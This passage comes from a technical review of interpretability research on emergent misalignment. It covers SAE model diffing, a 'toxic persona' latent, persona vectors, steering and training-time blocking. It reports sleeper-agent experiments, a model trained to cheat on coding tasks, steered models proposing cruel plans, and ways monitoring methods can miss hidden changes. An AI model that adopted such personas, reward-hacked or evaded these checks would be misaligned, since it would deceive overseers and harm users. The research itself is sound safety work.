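Letting the dictionary adapt removes that last limit, but an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model and its training data differs from the original SAE partly because the model has changed and partly because the text has. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed a way to separate these two effects.

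One way to compare latents is to fine-tune the SAE itself in stages, changing either the text or the model at each stage. One route first trains the SAE on the original model's activations on the new text, then switches to the fine-tuned model. The other route changes the model first and then the text. Each stage starts from the previous stage's SAE, so a latent can keep its identity while its direction rotates. Rotation during a stage that changes only the model suggests that fine-tuning changed the model. With framed data, a latent for teaching might rotate as soon as requests about a class enter the text, before the SAE is trained on the fine-tuned model.

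In Anthropic's first experiments with sleeper agents, the method was more sensitive than a crosscoder. The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train each, whereas a crosscoder can compare unrelated models. A forum post, *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, repeated the procedure on a sleeper agent made from TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, with single-model crosscoders in place of SAEs. It worked too, and the experiment took under an hour on one graphics card. However, sleeper agents are an easy test for this method, as they are for crosscoders.

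### The toxic persona latent

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses OpenAI's access to GPT-4o's activations to look for what changes inside the model when it becomes misaligned.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each field they made separate sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and they added secure and insecure code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the wrong sets made it broadly misaligned, while the correct sets did not. The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A judge stricter than the one in the original experiments graded answers to 44 prompts from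 1 to 5 for malice or illegality, and only a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned.

The group also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. This produced misalignment too, and the phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the model's written reasoning. The result counts against a pure surface account, because a numerical reward contains no sample text for the model to copy.

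They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token, on activations from a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pre-training documents as input. They applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents. For the 40 with the strongest effects, they tuned the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the best ten.

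The strongest of those ten latents ranks tenth by size of increase, and none of the nine ranked above it is among the ten. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat logs, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play a character. Its peak activation is higher on a persona jailbreak than on an ordinary instruction 96% of the time, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak 93% of the time. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

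Six of the other nine latents involve sarcasm, mockery or understatement. One, labelled "what not to do", activates on sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense, which is uncomfortably close to the wording of training text framed as an example to avoid.

The ten latents also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire latent produced factual errors. In a comparison with one training run per dataset, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice had a more active understatement latent instead. So part of what the method identifies as character is a style of speaking that matches the training data.

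A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning would make the toxic persona latent more active. Adding the latent's direction to the original model, without any training, lowered the prediction loss on every dataset of wrong advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The model can therefore predict wrong advice better by making its existing representation of this persona more active.

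### Shifts that appear before misaligned answers

The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in this collection, which included the models trained on correct advice. The group had chosen the latent partly for its behaviour in some of these models, so the perfect score overstates how well the latent would classify new ones.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code was bad. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, where the misalignment score was zero. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same evaluation but was more deceptive on others. A model trained on framed data could likewise give clean answers while having a weak form of the change that unframed training produces. A rise in the latent's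 activation would not prove this on its own, since nobody has established how large the rise must be before it indicates anything about the model's character.

Fine-tuning that reverses misalignment also leaves traces in the model. For GPT-4o trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on secure code reduced the misalignment score to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each. (The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140.) Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps. However, the toxic persona latent fell without returning to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Some of the broader misbehaviour faded more slowly than the misaligned answers to the standard questions and had not fully disappeared after 180 steps.

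The analysis so far used prompts already known to bring out the misalignment. To test the method without them, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using 100 examples from each training set. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor reading the top 100 descriptions would have found all four, but two of the ten important latents ranked outside the top 1,000.

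### Latents that fall

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some latents less active. In *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 follow-up from OpenAI, Tom Dupré la Tour used the same SAE to examine the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. When he added latents back to the misaligned models, several of those that best repaired the models were related to answers in question-and-answer text, or to advice and explanation.

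The latent with the largest decrease, which Dupré la Tour calls the assistant persona, also repaired the misaligned models best. Adding it brought both the misalignment score and the incoherence score below 1% in every misaligned model, while the other repairing latents made answers less coherent. On web pages, it is most active on instructional writing that resembles ChatGPT's usual tone. In conversations, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other latent in the dictionary is as active.

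Adding the toxic persona makes a good model misaligned, and subtracting it repairs a misaligned one, but many of the latents that repair misalignment when added do little harm when subtracted. Steering against the assistant persona produced answers that a model described as "creative, abstract, and whimsical", while steering toward it produced clear, practical advice. He concludes that the rising latents drive misalignment and the falling ones protect against it.

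The latent that best restores good behaviour is tied to a template marker and to a style of explanation, which makes it hard to separate character from format. A framed dataset that changed how the assistant's turn begins, or made its answers less like advice, might lower this latent without making the model malicious. A fall in this latent is therefore weaker evidence of a change in character than a rise in the toxic persona latent.

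### Four open-weight models with matched controls

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured shifts from a domain-matched control, whereas the OpenAI ranking measured them from the original model. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and compared each with its control on 44 prompts, using SAEs that others had released. They used a single random seed throughout.

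The harmful answers led to misalignment rates of 16.67% to 35%. None of the controls exceeded 0.42%, which is one answer out of 240. Only 7% to 27% of latents moved, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the movement.

Even with the matched controls, most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment and concerned conversation structure, prompt structure or particular tokens. In all four models, the 200 also included latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. Latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers, while prompt structure dominated the early layers and output structure the later ones. A raw list of shifted latents therefore mostly reflects format changes, and a frame that adds its own wording to every example would presumably add more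 of them.

The group read the latents' descriptions to pick candidate latents from the lists, then steered the aligned models with those latents. Each latent's result is the highest misalignment rate it produced at any steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

| Model | Candidates | Induced misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
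| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.08% | 25.42–35.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.00% | 16.67–27.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.58% | 22.92–27.08% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.25% | 20.74–26.67% |

Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) worked. The latent that reached 62% in Gemma 3 activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona latent. When steered with it, Gemma described itself as a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical. The 62% rate is almost twice the rate after fine-tuning. This shows that steering with the latent can cause misbehaviour, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour the latent explains.

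Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top-200 pool in each model. The average best rate was 0.06% for Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% for Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the hand-picked candidates. The hand-picked candidates had a slight advantage because promising ones were tested at some extra steering strengths. The results suggest that most of the many format latents in the pool have little steering effect. The size of a latent's shift did not predict its steering effect either, so reading only the top few entries, or counting the persona latents among them, reveals little about what controls the model.

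Repair was less specific. Subtracting a Gemma 2 latent that produces megalomaniac declarations when added brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fields. But subtracting the latents that most strongly induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently repair the misaligned versions of those models. Adding back latents whose activation had fallen during fine-tuning worked about as well as subtraction. In the models trained on medical advice, adding a latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced Llama's misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%, and adding one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 27.50% to 1.25%. Politeness is usually considered a matter of style, so if adding it can remove misalignment, a successful repair does not by itself show that a latent is part of the model's character.

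### Texts about villains

To find where the misalignment-inducing latents come from, the group searched a million web documents for the ones that most activate 23 of these latents. The web documents are a stand-in for the models' real pre-training data, which is not public. The search results included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. If these documents teach a model about villains, fine-tuning on them might make the model behave like one.

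Fine-tuning on a latent's top documents did not reliably produce misalignment. The researchers first used each latent's top 1,000 documents, unedited, as responses to a generic prompt. The matching latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of them it entered the top 200. But the outputs often read like web text rather than answers. For three of the latents, the researchers then had a language model write a question to fit each document and clean up the text while keeping its content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a Gemma 3 model that was incoherent 32.08% of the time.

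GPT-4o-mini then wrote new instruction-response pairs, using the documents only as inspiration. Gemma 3 trained on these pairs reached 10.42%, with incoherence just under 10%. Gemma 2, trained on pairs derived from the *other* model's latent, reached 10.83% with only 5% incoherence. Pairs inspired by random documents had a smaller effect, 3.96% for Gemma 3 at the same learning rate. The theme therefore contributes, but the effect also depends on something in the synthetic versions.

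That something could be the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing, because the synthetic pairs differ from the cleaned-up documents in both. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the assistant role, and that well-formed answers are an efficient way to do this. Wang and colleagues found a related result when they used datasets written by people. The toxic persona latent barely changed, and the misalignment they saw was accompanied by incoherence. Misalignment and incoherence both declined when GPT-4o lightly rewrote the human responses.

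The raw documents are the most instructive case for framed data. A latent about villains can become more active because the model has learned to produce text about villains, even if the assistant hasn't become one. Training on data with an educational frame might likewise increase the activation of a latent about security flaws or deception. Determining whose attitude the latent now represents requires behavioural evidence or an intervention, because the activation shift shows only that the concept is more active.

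### Blocking the latents during training

Steering acts on a finished model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervene while the model is learning. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice, ranked the latents of a layer-20 SAE by activation shift, and kept 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original and repair it in the fine-tuned model. Then they started again from the original, with an extra penalty:

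L_block = average over response tokens of [Σ over rising latents ReLU(z_new − z_old)² + Σ over falling latents ReLU(z_old − z_new)²]

z_old is a latent's activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and z_new is its activation on the same text in the model being trained. A rising latent that goes from 1 to 3 adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while one that goes from 1 to 0.5 adds nothing. The total loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λ × L_block.

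Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of test prompts were misaligned. With λ = 1,000 the figure was 21%, and with λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the SAE worked better, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with incoherence near its normal level. The models still learned to give bad financial advice. The 20 latents found with the financial data also worked for other subjects. Across six fields, at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average and performance on the narrow task by about 4%. In the paper's own comparison, this was a better trade-off than inoculation prompting.

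Penalising random latents, or those with the largest shifts, reduced misalignment only partly or not at all. This agrees with the steering results and also shows that ordinary fine-tuning relies on these latents while the misalignment develops.

After several more passes through the data, however, the misalignment came back even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not stop it, but replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's as each token was generated did, so the relevant signal was already present at that layer. A new search there found other latents that could steer the model, and blocking those as well kept misalignment lower, so it had apparently returned through different latents in the same layer.

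A model fine-tuned on framed data may therefore have changed along other directions even if its toxic persona latent has not moved. This risk is probably smaller than in BLOCK-EM, where the penalty pushed training away from the known latents. Still, finding no change in a short list of latents does not show that a frame prevented the change.

### How far to trust the dictionary

An SAE is a trained network, and its latents may not match the units a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by fixing the decoder's directions at random values and training the rest. On Gemma 2 2B, a normal SAE of one common type explained 85% of the variance in the activations, and the random version explained 58%. A "soft-frozen" version, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting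 points, explained 79%. Its latents scored 0.88 for how easily they could be described in words, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. It also matched the normal SAE on a test of causal editing, where the fully random version did worse.

The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in a direction that training chose. That is a large component in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. But the result does show that good reconstruction and readable descriptions are poor evidence that an SAE has found the right latents. In artificial data with 3,200 known features of very different frequencies, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, while still explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth,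 TopK, which OpenAI used, recovered 43%. SAEs with this bias toward frequent features would tend to miss a rare concept that matters only under a particular frame.

Steering addresses part of this objection. If adding one vector makes a well-behaved model malicious, and adding others from the same dictionary does not, then that vector matters whether or not it is one of the model's natural units. However, steering cannot reveal a direction the dictionary missed.

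Two dictionaries for the same model may also disagree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and tried to match each latent to one in a version trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a match only when the encoder and decoder gave the same partner, both with cosine similarity above 0.7. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a match after 5 million training tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token version. The paper varies the amount of data, not the random seed, but it cites earlier work that found large differences between seeds too. Some of that work suggests that the unstable latents still cluster in stable subspaces, so two dictionaries might divide the same region differently.

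This problem leaves the results of successful steering experiments intact, since the vector used exists and has its effect, but it weakens claims about particular latents. The findings that ten latents control misalignment in GPT-4o, and that sarcasm is separate from toxicity there, could depend on one training run of one SAE. Three of the four inducing latents that Vetter and colleagues found in Llama also appear in earlier work by Arditi and Chen, but both studies used the same SAE. The similar jailbreak personas in GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are better evidence, because both the models and the SAEs differ.

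The latents' labels are another weakness, because language models wrote many of them from the texts that activate each latent most, and those texts may not represent its ordinary use. Vetter and colleagues chose candidate latents by their labels and acknowledge that they may have overlooked some whose labels sounded harmless. Steering can correct a label by showing how a latent affects the output, but only for latents that someone thought worth steering. BLOCK-EM avoids this problem by selecting latents only by their measured effects.

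Last, the SAE is usually trained on a different model from the one being studied. OpenAI trained its SAE on the GPT-4o base model and applied it to chat models. Wang and colleagues expected representations to stay similar enough for this to work after a brief fine-tune, but thought longer training might require crosscoders. Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked that their SAE still reconstructed activations well during extended training, but given the random-decoder results, good reconstruction is only mild reassurance about what the latents mean.

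Steering alone can't show that a rise in a latent's activation contributes to misalignment, because steering uses the latent's decoder direction while the measured activation depends on its encoder. Suppose that fine-tuning changes how a model represents medical terms, and the new representation happens to overlap with the encoder direction of a persona latent. The latent's activation rises, and adding its decoder direction still makes the original model malicious, but the rise has nothing to do with malice. To test whether the rise matters, an experimenter has to hold the activation at its old level and see whether the misalignment goes away. BLOCK-EM's penalty does roughly that, and the misalignment went away but returned with longer training.

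## Measuring movement along named character traits

A researcher using a sparse autoencoder has to find the right latent among thousands. For a trait that already has a name, constructing a single direction and using it to both measure and steer the trait is simpler. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Persona Vectors* with little more than the trait's name and a short description. They tested the method on evil, sycophancy and hallucination in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

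### From a description to a direction

Given the trait's description, a language model writes five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt asking for the trait and one for its opposite. It also writes questions that the model under study should answer differently under the two prompts, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet that has a lot of cash inside. The model under study answers 20 of these questions under each prompt, and the researchers keep another 20 for testing. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't fit their prompt. Without this filter, a model that refuses to play an evil assistant would give them a vector that partly represents refusal.

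The persona vector at layer ℓ is a difference of two averages:

v_ℓ = (mean of h_ℓ(x) over answers that show the trait) − (mean of h_ℓ(x) over answers that suppress it)

Here h_ℓ(x) is the residual-stream activation at layer ℓ, averaged over the tokens of answer x. This gives one vector per layer. The researchers steer with each vector and keep the one that brings out the trait most strongly.

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps their other differences. These can include tone, length and perhaps a trace of being told to play a part. Such a trace would be a problem for framed data, because a training prompt like "You are a malicious, evil assistant" closely resembles the prompts that produce the vector.

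### Shift and projection difference

Write v̂ for the persona vector scaled to length one. The shift after fine-tuning is

shift = (mean of h_ft over prompts − mean of h_base over prompts) · v̂

Chen and colleagues take these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Both models have processed identical text at that point, so the shift cannot come from one of them having written something nastier. An average over response tokens would also reflect differences in what the two models wrote.

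The projection difference scores a training set D before anyone trains on it:

ΔP = mean over (x, y) in D of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v̂

In this formula, y is the training response, y′ is the original model's own answer to the same prompt, and a(x, y) is the original model's activation averaged over the response. If the training response has a projection of 5 and the model's own answer has a projection of 1, the example scores 4. A frame changes the prompt x and therefore y′, so the same response can score differently with and without the frame.

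A two-dimensional example shows how the shift can mislead. Let the first coordinate represent malice and the second medical vocabulary, so that v̂ = (1, 0). The original model's mean activation is (1, 2). Training on bad medical advice moves it to (4, 6), and training on good advice moves it to (1.5, 6). The shifts are (3, 4) and (0.5, 4), and their projections onto v̂ are 3 and 0.5. The bad-advice shift has length 5, so its cosine with the trait is 0.6. The rest of that shift is a change of 4 in medical vocabulary, which training on good advice also produces.

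Suppose the evil answers used for extraction mentioned poisons and drugs more often, so that the vector came out as (0.8, 0.6). The projections are then 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 for bad advice and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 = 2.8 for good advice. The good advice now appears to have made the model more than half as evil as the bad advice did. Subtracting the good-advice control's projection removes the contribution of the shared vocabulary and leaves 2.0, so a domain-matched control matters as much here as it does for SAE latents.

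### Correlations with the wrong trait

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their two models on datasets that bring out the three traits to different degrees, and on others with flawed answers in fields such as medicine, code and maths. The correlation between the shift along a trait's vector and the judge's score for that trait ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the trait and the model. The correlation with scores for the *other* traits ranged from 0.34 to 0.86.

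Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, which is 58% to 94% for the matching trait and 12% to 74% for the wrong one. The matching vector does better, but the ranges overlap. A large shift along the evil vector is therefore good evidence that the model's character has changed in some way, but much weaker evidence that its malice has changed.

Some of the overlap may be genuine, since wrong answers in a training set could make a model both more malicious and more prone to invent facts. But the vectors themselves also overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlated directions for personality traits such as agreeableness and openness. Forcing all the directions to be orthogonal removed the correlations but made steering much less effective, so the method separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The shared component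 apparently contributes to steering, which means that a researcher cannot get a trait-specific vector just by removing that component.

Part of the shift that fine-tuning produces is the same whichever trait is trained. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and measured each copy's mean shift on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines between the shifts were positive, even for opposite behavioural traits. One shared axis, which seems to represent having been fine-tuned at all, accounted for 52% of each shift's length. If the rest of each shift were unrelated to the others, this shared part alone would give any two shifts a cosine of about 0.52² = 0.27.

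In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors extracted from contrasting prompts have strongly negative cosine similarities when they represent opposing traits. The extraction method partly guarantees this, since swapping the two prompts reverses the vector's sign. So a model's activations can contain an axis from kindness to cruelty even if training towards kindness and training towards cruelty don't move the model in opposite directions.

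### One name, several directions

The extracted vector also depends on how the researcher elicits the trait. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) built three evil vectors for the base model OLMo-3-7B by having it continue descriptions of an evil character, conversations involving one, or stories about one. The vectors had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5. Steering with each of them raised the evil score, by an average of 9.9 to 12.8 points from a baseline of 1.6, but the kinds of evil differed. The description vector produced more attacks by characters who felt insulted, while the conversation vector produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism.

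Changing the judge mattered far less. Vectors from the same kind of prompt, filtered by two different judges, had cosines of 0.93 to 0.99.

A shift of 3 along one of these evil directions may register as less than 1.5 along another. A small projection on a single evil vector therefore cannot rule out a change of character, and a careful study of framed data would use vectors from several kinds of prompt. Successful steering does not settle which of them is correct. In the same experiments, vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints, after about 0.22% of pre-training, had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones and could still steer the finished chat model. (That result does support the view that fine-tuning draws on characters the model already represents.)

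A direction can also be found without describing the trait, by comparing a misaligned fine-tuned model's activations on misaligned behaviour with its activations on aligned behaviour. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction this way from a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fine-tuned with nine rank-one adapters. Removing that direction also suppressed misalignment in models with larger adapters and in models trained on other harmful datasets, which suggests that different ways of misaligning a model produce similar representations. If the aligned activations come from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, the direction also reflects format and whatever else fine-tuning changed.

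Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found less convergence. They extracted directions from Qwen2.5-32B models trained on insecure code and on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They compared the directions after whitening, which rescales the activation space so that a few high-variance directions cannot make all the extracted directions look similar. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines of 0.03 to 0.12. Directions from repeated training runs on the same code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low values. Whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The metric may therefore explain part of the disagreement with Soligo and colleagues, but not all of it, because removing the code direction from a medical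 model had no effect in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments.

### Most of the movement is something else

Drake and Eberstadt also measured how much of each model's total shift lies along the misalignment direction. For rank-32 adapters trained on insecure code, the cosine between the shift and this direction was +0.11 in the instruction-tuned model and +0.15 in the base model. For secure code it was about zero. They also measured the shift along a second axis, the difference between the instruction-tuned model and its base. Every fine-tuned version of the instruction-tuned model had moved back towards the base, with cosines of −0.75 to −0.80, whether its training code was secure or not.

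A cosine of 0.11 means that only about 1% of the shift's squared length lies along the misalignment direction, whereas a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to 56%. The large movement is the uninformative one. A general measure of distance from the original model would have flagged the secure-code models just as strongly. (The comparison does favour the insecure-code adapters a little, because the researchers estimated the misalignment direction from models of that kind.)

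The training method also affected the measurement. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights instead of training an adapter, the model moved slightly against the direction, by an average of −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code across four runs. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.34% of the time, compared with 3.41% with an adapter. Among adapters, raising the rank from 1 to 64 lowered the misalignment rate from 10.4% to 1.3% and the cosine from +0.17 to +0.05. The misalignment rates are shares of all answers, including incoherent ones. Researchers can therefore compare a framed and an unframed model on this measure only if they train both in the same way and at the same rank.

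### Transplanting and removing the direction

To test whether the direction can cause misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt extracted it from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training and had not been trained on the harmful data. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, averaged over directions from three training runs, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. In a larger test of the direction from one run, the rates were 3.55% with that direction, 0.90% with a random one and 0.55% with nothing added. A direction for sentiment, which has a meaning but no connection to misalignment, gave 0.38%.

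These effects are small, and a fourth run was unusable because its model produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. The result is still fairly convincing because the sentiment control shows that not every meaningful direction produces the effect when added.

For the opposite test, they needed a model with more misalignment to remove, so they used one they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Projecting the model's own misalignment direction out of the best band of layers reduced the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while projecting out a random direction left it at about 22%. With 800 answers per condition, sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is not due to chance. Projecting the misalignment direction out of every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

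So the direction accounts for roughly half of this model's misalignment, or more if some damage is acceptable. The rest could lie along other directions or in other layers. The test also removes any component the original model had along v̂, so it does not show that restoring that component to its original level would have reduced misalignment as much.

### Steering while the model trains

Experimenters can also use persona vectors to influence what a model learns. Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering, in which the experimenter adds the vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Adding an "evil" vector during training can keep the model from becoming more evil, because the vector supplies a shift that the weights would otherwise learn to produce. Suppose that fitting the training answers requires a displacement of 3 along v̂. If the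 experimenter supplies all 3, training doesn't need to change the weights to move the model in that direction, and the displacement returns to zero when the addition stops.

The same arithmetic explains why steering *away* from the trait can backfire. If the experimenter subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to learn a displacement of 5 to fit the answers, and that full displacement remains when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt observed something like this in Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2% of answers were misaligned, averaged over three runs. Steering away from the misalignment direction raised this to 49.7%, while steering with random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

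In another experiment, removing the direction during training had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt projected it out at every step while training rank-32 adapters on insecure code, then tested the model without the projection. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they projected out a random direction and 4.75% with no intervention. They attribute the contrast between the experiments to the training data, on the view that misalignment is an easy shortcut for learning insecure code but an integral part of what a model learns from openly harmful advice.

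However, the two experiments differ in more than their data. One used full fine-tuning of a 7B model, and the other used adapters on a 32B model. The interventions also differ. Training can offset a fixed subtraction by increasing the model's movement along the direction, but a projection removes that increase too, so training does not favor it. Projecting out the direction during training on the bad medical advice would help separate these explanations.

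Preventative steering has side effects that are relevant to what the vectors represent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) applied it to hallucination and sycophancy in three Qwen and Llama models. They increased the steering strength from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

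| Model, trained on hallucination data | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the change in compliance came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. So the hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and steering may have counteracted that. Another set of unsafe prompts showed less improvement, and each data point comes from one training run. With sycophancy, the safety measures moved less and sometimes in opposite directions. If a vector labeled "hallucination" partly represents refusal, a shift along it after framed fine-tuning might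 mean only that the model now refuses less.

### Distance from the default assistant

A broader measure is how far a model has moved from its usual character, regardless of what it has become. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, ranging from analyst and reviewer to ghost and swarm. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five system prompts. The assistant axis is a model's mean activation as the default assistant minus its mean activation across the roles it fully adopted. This axis closely matches the first principal component of the roles, the direction along which they vary most, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

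Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities. When steered this way and told to be an economist, Qwen 3 32B described being born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models' writing often became mystical and theatrical. Steering towards the assistant end made the models resist jailbreaks that assign them a harmful character.

The axis is only a rough guide to harm, though. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied with more harmful requests. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its default character, not which character it has moved toward. Teacher is among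 the roles most similar to the default assistant in Llama 3.3 70B, so an educational frame might leave the model's position on the axis almost unchanged, whatever else the model learned.

The measurement also depends heavily on the prompt. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position. (Lu and colleagues were studying drift within conversations, not fine-tuning.)

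They also devised a gentler intervention than projecting out. Activation capping sets a minimum τ for the projection on the axis and changes an activation only when it falls below that:

h′ = h − v̂ × min(h · v̂ − τ, 0)

With τ = 4, a projection of 6 stays the same and a projection of 1 rises to 4. Applying this to several layers at once reduced harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four capability tests. For a fine-tuned model, the same formula with the sign reversed could hold the projection on a misalignment direction at the original model's normal level. That is closer to the intended test than projecting the direction out.

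### Null vectors and missing vectors

Researchers commonly compare a persona vector with a random vector of the same length, to check that a disturbance of that size does not produce the effect by itself. They can also shuffle the labels, assigning the same answers to the two groups at random before subtracting, to check whether the answers yield a vector that steers the model even when they are not sorted by trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran both kinds of control for their steering experiments.

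A vector should pass these tests, but they are easy to pass when the measurement is a shift. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 with the shift. The vector for an unrelated trait will usually have a larger one, because traits overlap and fine-tuned models drift in a common direction. The cross-trait correlations of Chen and colleagues, the sentiment direction of Drake and Eberstadt, and a control model trained on good answers are harder tests.

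The standard recipe produces no vector for some traits. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model already scores at least 70 out of 100 and steering adds at most 10 points. A trait is steerable if the model starts below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points, and intractable if steering has little effect or the recipe fails. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen and none were intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable and four were intractable. The recipe produced no "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil answers when the word appeared in its system prompt.

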